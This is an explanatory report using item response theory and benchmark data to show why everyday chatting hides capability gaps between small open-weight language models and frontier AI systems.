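# Why casual impressions understate capability gaps between small open models and frontier systems

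## Small open models, frontier systems and the puzzle of similar impressions

Anyone with a powerful gaming computer can now download a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, and run it at home. People who ask such a model and a leading commercial system everyday questions often find the two about equally good, but the commercial system scores much higher on tests of hard questions.

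Two models from early 2025 show how large the mismatch can be. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the record for this pair is unusually complete. In January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, which at its "high" setting reasons at length before it answers. Six weeks later Google released Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough for a home computer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, lists both in a comparison of models that can run on home computers with the leading models of their day. On Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, both had a rating of 1,363, which implies that voters choosing between them would pick each about half the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, Gemma 3 got 43% right and o3-mini 77%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the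 Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Gemma 3 scored 25 and o3-mini 55.

Other pairs in Epoch's data behave differently:

| Model | Fits on one consumer graphics card | Arena rating | GPQA Diamond (%) | Intelligence Index (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 1,363 | 43 | 25 |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 1,363 | 77 | 55 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | yes | 1,346 | 67 | 44 |
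| o1-mini | no | 1,335 | 60 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 1,225 | 30 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 1,169 | 56 | 32 |

Qwen3 32B and o1-mini are close on all three measures, as one would expect if votes and tests tracked the same thing. With Llama 3 8B and QwQ-32B-Preview, voters preferred the model that did far worse on the tests. Across the whole data set, votes roughly follow ability, from Mistral 7B at 1,113 to GPT-5 at 1,461. They also don't favor small models on average. Epoch AI found that models that can be run at home trailed the leaders by 12.4 months on Arena, compared with six to seven and a half months on the test-based measures. The puzzle is therefore narrower than the Gemma case suggests. Thousands of pooled votes can usually reveal a difference between a small model and a leading one, but one person who chats with both for an afternoon may well not notice it.

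### Terms

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. "Open source" is a stricter term, though many people use the two interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the training data information the definition requires.

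A *small open model* is an open-weight model that runs on one consumer graphics card, which today means roughly 40 billion parameters or fewer. Epoch AI calculated that limit from the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes (29.8 gibibytes). The model's working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes about 6.6 gibibytes, and supporting software takes about 2, which leaves about 21 for the weights. Users normally compress each weight to around four bits, which reduces quality somewhat. At an average of 0.54 bytes per weight, about 40 billion weights fit. Some reasoning models produce 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 gibibytes and, by the same arithmetic, lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

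A *frontier system* is one of the most capable AI systems available at a given date. For example, o3-mini was a frontier system in January 2025 but would not be one now. Large open models fall between small open models and frontier systems. Anyone can download them, but they need a server to run. This report calls these three groups *capability tiers*, because the models in each have similar ability. Much confusion in this debate comes from readers taking claims about "open models" that are true of large ones and applying them to the small model on their own laptop.

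A *casual impression* is a judgement of a model formed from ordinary use, without chosen test questions or checked answers. The investor Tunguz gave a typical one in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*, after he put the small open model Qwen3.8-27B into the software agent he works with. He wrote that it "works brilliantly" and that a laptop can now run a model "as capable as nearly anything in the cloud". He also cited a test score in support, discussed below.

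### Benchmarks and blind votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same tasks, so the scores are comparable, and its designers can make the tasks as hard as they like. But once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps changing the tests in its index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 dropped three widely used tests that the top models had largely mastered. Version 5.0.2, current in late 2026, combines nine evaluations, including office work, programming in a terminal and research-level physics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models*. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The unchanged Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 and 20 in November.

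Arena collects blind preference votes. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes before learning which was which. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes millions of users ranking models this way. Visitors bring their own requests, which no benchmark can offer. But nobody has to check whether the preferred answer was correct, so a rating combines many casual impressions formed without knowing the models' names.

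### The models of late 2026

The newest small open model of note is Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at each step, which makes it fast. The compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). However, the Hugging Face download page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion parameters, and by Epoch's arithmetic a model of that size would not fit on one card. According to the headline of 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), 18 gigabytes of memory is enough, which agrees with the smaller count.

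Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exam questions. The scores below for small models come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a page comparing models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The scores for larger models come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

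| Tier | Model | Developer | Parameters | Progress Index, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier system | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | undisclosed | 368 |
| Large open model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 337 |
| Large open model | Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 323 |
| Small open model | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 300 |
| Small open model | Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 billion | 300 |
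| Small open model | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | 299 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models are also in the top tier. The best small open models score 68 points below the leader. More than half of that gap, 37 points, is between them and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with seventy times as many parameters as a consumer graphics card can hold. Whether a model is open or closed is therefore a poor guide to what a home user is missing.

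Mozilla reached a similar result in September 2026 with an older version of the Intelligence Index (4.1.1). The best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on one graphics card scored 23 points below. Some data-centre cards have far more memory than a gaming card, so the gap for a home user is at least as large. The same publication opens with the headline that open models have "caught up" on capability and price, because the best open model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader. Both figures are accurate, but the 23-point gap is more relevant to what a person can run at home.

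### Four explanations

The main explanation for why the models feel alike is that everyday requests are too easy. If a small open model and a frontier system can both write a polite e-mail or explain a tax term, the user sees two good answers and learns almost nothing about which model would handle a harder task. If this explanation is right, the same users should notice the difference as soon as they try harder tasks.

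OpenAI gave an early version of this explanation in March 2023. Its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, said that the difference between GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation but appears once a task is complex enough. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Both were OpenAI's own closed models, so the remark isn't directly about open-weight models. But OpenAI had every reason to promote the improvement at launch, which makes its admission about casual conversation more credible. Similarly, in a 2025 *Financial Times* column about GPT-5, quoted by Willison (2025), Elaine Moore described casual users as unimpressed and suggested that programming might be the model's saving grace. The evidence of disappointment in the quoted passage is thin, since it comes from YouTube comments, but the explanation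 does predict this split between casual users and programmers.

Mozilla applied the same reasoning to task length for leading open and closed models. Both can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and neither can handle tasks that take more than twelve, so only the tasks in between distinguish them. These limits are approximate, because Mozilla derived the range from an estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones, and because a closed model still succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks.

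A rival explanation is that everyday requests do separate the models, but users miss the errors because an invented date reads as smoothly as a correct one. There is good reason to take this seriously for small models. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that the small open model Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5, at its medium setting, on the Intelligence Index, with both scoring 42. On a separate test of factual knowledge and the tendency to make facts up, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 −10. The firm attributes the difference to size, since recall improves with more parameters and longer reasoning does not make up for it. Telling this explanation from the first requires checking the answers to ordinary requests, to see whether both models are right because the requests are easy or the small one is wrong more often without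 its users noticing.

Others hold that the gap is small and that casual users are right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another" and open-weight models more competitive than ever, but the first remark is about the leaders and the second does not single out models that fit on one card. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a better example in August, when Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, the score Tunguz also cited. That equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point short of GLM-5.2, an open model of 753 billion parameters. On the harder tests in version 5.0.2, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, while GLM-5.3, the same-sized successor to GLM-5.2, scores 32. Some of those twelve points may be real improvement in GLM. The rest would be a difference that the older tests were too easy to detect, in which case the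 first explanation applies to benchmarks as well as users. Epoch AI adds that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be larger than the scores suggest.

Finally, one can accept that the gap is real but deny that it matters for most uses. Test scores can't refute this view, because it is a claim about what people need. The developer survey in Mozilla's publication gives it some support. Asked about the challenges of working with open models, 17% of developers said that the models did not perform well enough, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. But half of the developers use both open and closed models, and they may well send the hard work to the closed ones, which would leave them little reason to complain about the open ones. Whether the gap matters also depends on who is asking. Someone who wants help with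 letters needs to know how a model handles typical requests, but someone judging whether a freely downloadable model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the hardest thing it can do, which casual conversation would not show.

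## How the difficulty of a question decides what it can reveal

Item response theory (IRT) comes from school and intelligence testing. A pupil's mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the exam's difficulty, so 60% on a hard exam may be a better performance than 90% on an easy one. IRT separates the two by estimating each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from one table of who solved which questions. When researchers apply it to AI, the test takers are language models, and an *item* is a single question or task with a scored answer.

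### The Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch based the simplest version on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of success, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch gave each person a number for ability and each item a number for easiness, and assumed that multiplying the two gives the odds of a correct answer. A person with ability 2 then has odds of 2 to 1 on an item with easiness 1, and 6 to 1 on an item with easiness 3. Rasch admitted that this assumption might seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial", but it has useful consequences.

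Statisticians now usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a subtraction. Write θ for the logarithm of ability and b for the logarithm of difficulty, where difficulty is one divided by easiness. The log of the odds is then θ − b, and the chance of success is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model, which Rasch introduced in a 1960 book and summarised in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961).

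The chance of solving an item, plotted against the test taker's ability, forms an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat near zero for weak test takers, rises through the middle, and flattens again just below 100% for strong ones. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and above 99% if it is five. Under the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape, and a harder item's curve lies further to the right.

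Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The zero point is a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, define ability as performance on a particular set of questions asked in a particular way, and warn against reading it as general intelligence.

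The chance P is difficult to observe in people because nobody can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering it. Rasch expected his subjects to soon recognise repeated items. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. It also has no memory of earlier attempts in separate sessions, so researchers can estimate P directly by running the same item many times. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* discusses this advantage over human testing.

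### Steep and shallow items

Rasch gave all items equally steep curves. In his 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, the American statistician Allan Birnbaum worked with a more general form that drops this restriction:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

This is the two-parameter model. The new parameter, a, is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises near the item's difficulty. When a is high, the curve is almost a step, so models just below that difficulty nearly always fail and models just above it nearly always succeed. When a is low, the curve is gentle, and strong and weak models succeed at similar rates. The Rasch model is the special case where a equals 1 for every item.

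Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Within every benchmark, the discrimination parameter *a* was roughly ten times as high for the most discriminating items as for the least. Statistical tests on all eight benchmarks rejected the hypothesis that items discriminate equally.

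The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) nevertheless uses the one-parameter model to compare AI systems' capabilities, citing its simplicity and strong predictive performance in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). This can be reasonable because differences in steepness partly average out over thousands of items, so a formula that ignores them can still rank models well. Those differences matter far more when judging what a handful of prompts can reveal.

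### Ceiling, floor and guessing

An item is at its *ceiling* when nearly every model solves it and at its *floor* when nearly none does. In either case the results no longer separate the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded items on which every model got the same result, along with any left unanswered, which cut their set from 5,255 items to 5,067. If every model solves an item, its difficulty, b, can't be estimated properly. The results show only that the item is easy for all of them, and the best-fitting value of b tends towards minus infinity.

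Whether an item is at its ceiling depends on which models are tested. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish a benchmark on which the best two or three models score about 95%, which can still separate the models below them, from one on which most models score above 90%, which is obsolete. Someone comparing a small open model with a frontier system therefore needs to check whether both are near the ceiling.

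Multiple-choice questions have a higher floor, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. A three-parameter model allows for this by adding a guessing rate c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

With four options, c is about 0.25, so the curve starts at 25% instead of zero. Guessing narrows the gaps between models' scores because only the remaining 75 percentage points depend on ability. In the opening example, Gemma 3 27B scored 43% on GPQA Diamond and o3-mini scored 77%, a gap of 34 points. If each model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, Gemma 3 knew about 24% of the answers and o3-mini about 69%, a gap of 45 points.

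### Two models on one item

Suppose that two models have abilities Δ apart and attempt the same item. Let m be the distance between the item's difficulty and the point halfway between the two abilities. Subtracting one model's chance of success from the other's gives, after some algebra,

difference = sinh(aΔ/2) / (cosh(am) + cosh(aΔ/2)).

The functions sinh and cosh are combinations of exponentials, and the only fact needed here is that cosh has its smallest value, 1, at zero and grows in both directions. The difference is therefore largest when m is zero, which means that the item lies exactly midway between the models. There the formula simplifies to

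largest difference = tanh(aΔ/4).

For a single item of discrimination a, the largest possible difference between two models' success rates follows a tanh function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap in ability grows. When a is 1, models one unit apart differ by at most 24 percentage points, and models four units apart by at most 76.

As the item gets easier, m grows, cosh(am) grows roughly as e^(am)/2, and the difference shrinks at the same exponential rate. This happens because the stronger model can't score above 100%, so its lead can't exceed the weaker model's failure rate, which falls exponentially near the ceiling as items get easier. The lead also shrinks as items get very hard, because it can't exceed the stronger model's success rate.

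### A gap of 460 points

CAISI reports abilities on its own scale, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap for a small open model may be different, but 460 points is a convenient example.

A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. This factor is the same for every item because CAISI's model has no discrimination parameter, but its effect on success rates depends heavily on the item's difficulty.

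The same capability gap between two models can produce a small or large difference in success rates, depending on how hard the question is. If the stronger model succeeds on an easy request 99.9% of the time, its odds of success are 999 to 1. The weaker model's odds are 14 times lower, about 71 to 1, which is a success rate of 98.6%. The weaker model fails fourteen times as often, yet the success rates are only 1.3 percentage points apart. On a question midway between the two models, 230 rating points below the stronger and 230 above the weaker, the odds of success are 3.8 to 1 for the stronger model and 1 to 3.8 for the weaker one. Their success rates are 79% and 21%, a difference of 58 percentage points.

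Making the easy request another 400 points easier shrinks the difference tenfold again, from 1.3 percentage points to 0.13. The table shows results for the same gap at several item difficulties. A *disagreement* is an item that one model solves and the other fails.

| Item | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Models disagree | Prompts needed for six disagreements, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
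| Very easy | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.5% | 400 |
| Easy | 99% | 88% | 13% | 45 |
| Moderate | 95% | 57% | 43% | 14 |
| Midway | 79% | 21% | 67% | 9 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.8% | 11% | 56 |
| Very hard | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 400 |

An item doesn't have to be exactly midway to be useful. If the stronger model solves an item 95% of the time, the item is easy for that model, but only 14 such prompts are needed to produce six disagreements. Comparisons become much slower when the solve rate is within a few percentage points of 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small change in difficulty, but it makes the comparison about nine times as slow.

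The table also shows why a benchmark's average score is a poor guide to whether it can separate two models. On a test with half very easy items and half very hard ones, as in the first and last rows, the stronger model would score 50.6% and the weaker 49.4%. Both scores are near the middle of the range, but the 460-point gap almost disappears because both models get almost all the easy items right and almost all the hard ones wrong.

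### What a disagreement reveals

Under the Rasch model, the weaker model does not win nearly as often as the stronger one on easy prompts, so the evidence from those prompts is not misleading in that way.

Call the two models' success rates p₁ for the stronger and p₂ for the weaker, and suppose that their results on an item are independent. The chance that only the stronger one succeeds is p₁(1 − p₂), and the chance that only the weaker one does is p₂(1 − p₁). Dividing one by the other gives

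p₁(1 − p₂) / p₂(1 − p₁) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)].

When only one of two models succeeds on an item, the odds that it is the stronger one equal the stronger model's odds of success divided by the weaker model's. In the Rasch model, the item's difficulty changes both models' odds by the same factor, so it cancels and leaves e^Δ, where Δ is the gap in ability. For a gap of 460 points, the ratio is about 14 to 1, so the stronger model is the one that succeeds in about 93% of disagreements, whether the item is a trivial request or a research problem. Rasch derived this result for two people answering one question and noted that it is "independent of which item was used".

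Difficulty changes how often the models disagree. They disagree on about one in 67 prompts for the very easy item and two in three for the midway item. Easy items therefore provide evidence less often, but that evidence is not biased. When the small model makes an error that the frontier system avoids, a user learns as much about which is stronger from an easy prompt as from a hard one.

When both models succeed or both fail on a question, the user learns nothing about which is stronger. If the models succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is p₁p₂, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped.

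Six disagreements are a reasonable target for someone who wants more than a hunch. If two models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and all six would go the same way only once in 32 attempts. With five disagreements, that would happen once in 16. If the models are 460 points apart, the stronger one wins all six about two times in three, and at least four of the six more than 99% of the time. Getting six disagreements takes about 9 prompts whose difficulty is midway between the two models' ratings, or about 400 very easy ones. Both counts assume that the user checks every answer and notices every failure.

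Few casual users compare two models on 400 prompts. Suppose someone sends 30 very easy prompts to two models that are 460 points apart. The chance of seeing no disagreement is 64%. If both models succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance would be 94%. Complete agreement is therefore only about one and a half times as likely with equal models as with these very unequal ones, so it is weak evidence of equality. The user mistakenly treats it as strong evidence, which it would be if the prompts were harder. With the same gap, five prompts of difficulty midway between the two models' levels would produce no disagreement only 0.4% of the time.

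Rasch didn't expect anyone to compare people in this way, because psychological tests usually have too few questions to produce enough disagreements. Benchmarks with thousands of items solve this problem for researchers, but a person who spends an afternoon chatting with two models still asks too few questions.

When a four-option question is very hard, both models mostly guess. They disagree on about 38% of such questions, far more than the 1.5% in the table, but the stronger model wins only 51% of the disagreements. Someone who quizzes two chatbots with such questions will see many differences, nearly all of them due to luck. On very easy questions, guessing makes hardly any difference, and the stronger model still wins 93% of the disagreements.

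### Item information

Statisticians summarise what one item can reveal about a model in a single number, the *item information*:

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is the squared slope of its curve divided by the random variation in a single result. The slope, aP(1 − P), measures how much the success rate P changes when ability changes a little. The random variation around that rate is P(1 − P), so the formula comes to a²P(1 − P). An item is informative when a small difference in ability would change the results by more than chance does.

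With a equal to 1, information peaks at 0.25, where the model has an even chance. At a success rate of 99% it is 0.0099, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. It takes about 250 items of the last kind to reveal as much about a model's ability as one item at the right difficulty. (The information from independent items adds up, so the precision of a whole test follows from that of its items.)

The formula is symmetrical in P and 1 − P, so an item that a model solves 0.1% of the time is exactly as uninformative as one that it solves 99.9% of the time. People easily forget this because very hard tests look rigorous. If a frontier system and a small open model both fail to prove a famous conjecture, we learn as little about the gap between them as if both had spelled "necessary" correctly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou included some tasks in their benchmark of logical proofs that no model could solve, to leave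 room for future progress. Such a task begins to separate models once some of them can solve it.

Discrimination is squared in the formula, so an item with a equal to 0.25 carries one-sixteenth as much information as an item of the same difficulty with a equal to 1, for a model with an even chance on each. If an item midway between the two models in the example had a equal to 0.25 instead of 1, their success rates would be 58% and 42%. The difference would shrink from 58 points to 16, even though the item's difficulty is right for comparing them.

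Easy items hide a gap by making disagreements between the models rare, whereas low discrimination makes those disagreements unreliable evidence of which model is stronger. On this item the models disagree about half the time, but the stronger model wins only 66% of the disagreements. Its odds of success are e^(aΔ) times the weaker model's, and that factor is now about 2 instead of 14. When a is zero, strong and weak models succeed equally often, and by Birnbaum's definition the item doesn't measure ability at all.

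In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) name unclear wording and demands for irrelevant knowledge as typical causes of low discrimination in school mathematics problems. Users' taste is probably another cause in chatbot requests. If someone asks for a birthday poem and judges it by whether they like it, a stronger model may be only slightly more likely to succeed. Opinions of the poem can vary a lot and still reveal little about the model's ability.

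Users also can't easily pick out more revealing questions by looking at them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for the questions in six benchmarks, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Most of these difficulties correlated weakly or not at all with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The number of steps correlated moderately with difficulty on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K (0.49), but not on the harder MATH set (−0.08). A person who asks both models a question that seems hard may therefore still have picked one that both get right. How well a question separates strong from weak test-takers is probably even harder to judge by eye. Worden and colleagues asked four large open models which of two problems better separated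 strong pupils from weak ones, and all four did worse than chance.

### When the assumptions fail

These results rest on assumptions that real models and prompts meet only approximately. The overview *Item Response Theory* from Columbia Public Health lists the standard assumptions: a single dominant trait, answers independent of each other once ability is accounted for, and item properties that stay the same whoever takes the test.

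The assumption of a single trait is the most doubtful one for language models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the Rasch and two-parameter models both put AI models in the same order on every item. They therefore can't describe an AI model that is better than its rival at mathematics but worse at programming. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight safety benchmarks and fitted the data poorly, while three factors accounted for 77%. That result may not carry over to capability, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which raises their scores on some safety benchmarks and lowers them on others.

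The earlier comparison of Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 is more direct evidence about small open models. The two score about the same on a broad index but far apart on factual knowledge. Because the gap depends on which ability a question tests, no single figure like 93% describes a disagreement between them. A user who asks only for help with reasoning could rightly find them equal, but one who asks for obscure dates would see them disagree far more often than their overall scores suggest.

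In a comparison by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and the large open model DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5%. On one of their own proof-writing tasks, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. The spread was 4 points on the easier test and 59 on the harder one, but easiness alone does not explain the smaller gap. On the proof task, Gemini's odds of success were about 29 times those of GPT-4.1. If that ratio also held on MATH 500, and its problems were all equally difficult, Gemini would have scored 99.5% instead of 91%. MATH 500 may mix trivial problems with a few that all three models fail, some of its problems may be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones or have faulty answer keys, or writing formal proofs may require a different ability.

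Independence means that, for a model of a *given* ability, success on one item doesn't make success on the next more likely. Results on different items still correlate strongly when test takers vary in ability, as Rasch pointed out his model predicts. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate the assumption, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. So can a long chat, where one early misunderstanding may spoil the next ten answers. Six disagreements from one conversation may amount to a single piece of evidence, in which case the counts of 9 and 400 prompts are too low.

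The formula also assumes that the two models answer the same item independently, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that related language models may not. For example, a small model that has learned from a frontier system's answers may repeat that system's mistakes. Disagreements then become rarer than the formula predicts. The disagreement rate can't fall below the gap between the models' success rates, however, so on the midway item it could drop only from 67% to 58%. If the success rates stayed the same, the stronger model would also win a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

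Finally, an item must be equally difficult for every model of the same ability. Kordi and colleagues found some support for this in tests of Qwen3 models, which they had not used in the fitting. Accuracy fell steadily from the items rated easiest to those rated hardest. But difficulty can depend on details that have little to do with the question. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% higher with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the developer of the large open model GLM-5.2. A question that has leaked into one model's training data is also easier for that model than its ability would suggest. A disagreement may then reflect the wording or the leak instead of ability, and the weaker model may win far more often than 7% of the time.

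Discrimination, or how sharply an item separates models, is the property most vulnerable to chance, because far fewer language models than human pupils are available to take a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. When an item seems to separate models very sharply, much of that may be due to which models happened to take the test.

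## How hard everyday requests are

The table for two models 460 points apart gives their difference at one level of difficulty at a time. Real users send a mixture of requests, so the gap a user meets is an average of those differences, weighted by how often each level comes up:

G = Σ w(b) × [P₁(b) − P₂(b)].

Here w(b) is the share of the user's requests with difficulty b, and P₁(b) and P₂(b) are the stronger and weaker models' chances of success at that difficulty. Replacing the bracketed term with the chance that the models disagree gives the share of requests from which the user could learn which model is stronger.

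The shares below are for a light chat user, who asks mostly for letters, recipes and explanations, and a programmer who delegates long tasks. They are only illustrative, because no study has measured such shares directly.

| Difficulty | Difference in success rates (points) | Light chat user's requests | Programmer's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.3 | 90% | 30% |
| Easy | 11 | 8% | 20% |
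| Moderate | 38 | 2% | 25% |
| Midway | 58 | 0% | 15% |
| Hard | 9 | 0% | 10% |
| Average gap | | 2.8 points | 22 points |
| Models disagree | | 3% of requests | 25% of requests |

Both people are comparing the same two models, but the light user needs about 180 requests to see six disagreements and the programmer needs 24.

Only one in ten of the light user's requests is harder than "very easy", yet those requests account for almost 60% of the gap. Replacing five very easy requests in every hundred with five midway ones would double it. To predict what someone will notice, we therefore need to know how often they ask for something moderately hard, which matters much more than how hard their typical request is.

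### What people ask for

The most direct attempt to grade real requests comes from the team behind Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, had the open-weight model Llama-3-70B-Instruct check more than a million visitors' prompts against seven criteria:

- specificity: the prompt asks for a specific output
- domain knowledge: it covers one or more specialist fields
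- complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables
- problem-solving: the model must actively work something out
- creativity
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct
- real-world application

A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. About 20% of prompts scored six or more, and these became Arena's "Hard Prompts" category. Specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common criteria, while problem-solving and complexity were fairly rare.

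Among the published examples, "hello" scores zero, "what is cake" scores one, and a request for ten sentences that end in the word "apple" scores three. A request for a hydroponic nutrient solution recipe for lettuce, with exact amounts, scores six, as does a long question about running a home e-mail server over two internet connections. The only example that scores seven is a request for a Python program whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud.

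The 20% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary use. Arena's visitors come to compare models, and some will choose prompts they expect to be difficult. Others type a greeting. The team removed 8.6% of all votes when it limited the thousand or so most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, to 25 copies each.

OpenAI has better data on what people ask when they aren't testing anything. In 2025 its economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, three-quarters concerned practical guidance, information or writing. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked for work such as a draft, plan or program, and 11% were personal reflection or play. Gizmodo put the share about computer programming at only 4.2%.

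Private use had changed little by the following summer. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that asking for information was still the largest category outside work, although people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something when they were at work. The fastest-growing use was making and analysing images and other media, which made up 7.8% of messages.

These studies classify messages by topic and purpose, not difficulty. "Practical guidance" could include both how to boil an egg and how five medicines interact. The data are consistent with most requests being easy, but we can't use them to set the weights in the formula.

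### How many requests a small model already handles

Another approach is to give small models real requests and count the successes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) did this with more than twenty "local" models and about a million requests. Half were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions from NaturalReasoning, which covers subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Another 38,500 came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every request was a single message with no follow-up.

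Unlike the reasoning questions and tests, the chat prompts had no reference answers, so a language model judged each local model's answer against one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A win or a tie counted as success for the local model.

In the headline result, local models can handle 88.7% of the requests, but a request counts as handled if *any* of the twenty-odd models succeeded. This rule is generous. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if twenty models each guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled about 71%. It needs far more memory than a consumer graphics card has, but it qualified as local because it uses fewer than 20 billion of its 120 billion parameters at each step.

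Many of the tested models do fit on one card. Here are two of the strongest of them, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, beside two frontier systems of the time:

| Model | Chat: wins or ties (%) | NaturalReasoning (%) | MMLU Pro (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 83 | 87 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 78 | 87 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 70 | 78 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77 | 67 | 73 | 49 |

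If chat requests are easier than NaturalReasoning questions, the gap between models should be smaller on chat. The gap between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 fits this, at 5 points on chat and 16 on NaturalReasoning. But the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly larger on chat, at 12 points compared with 11.

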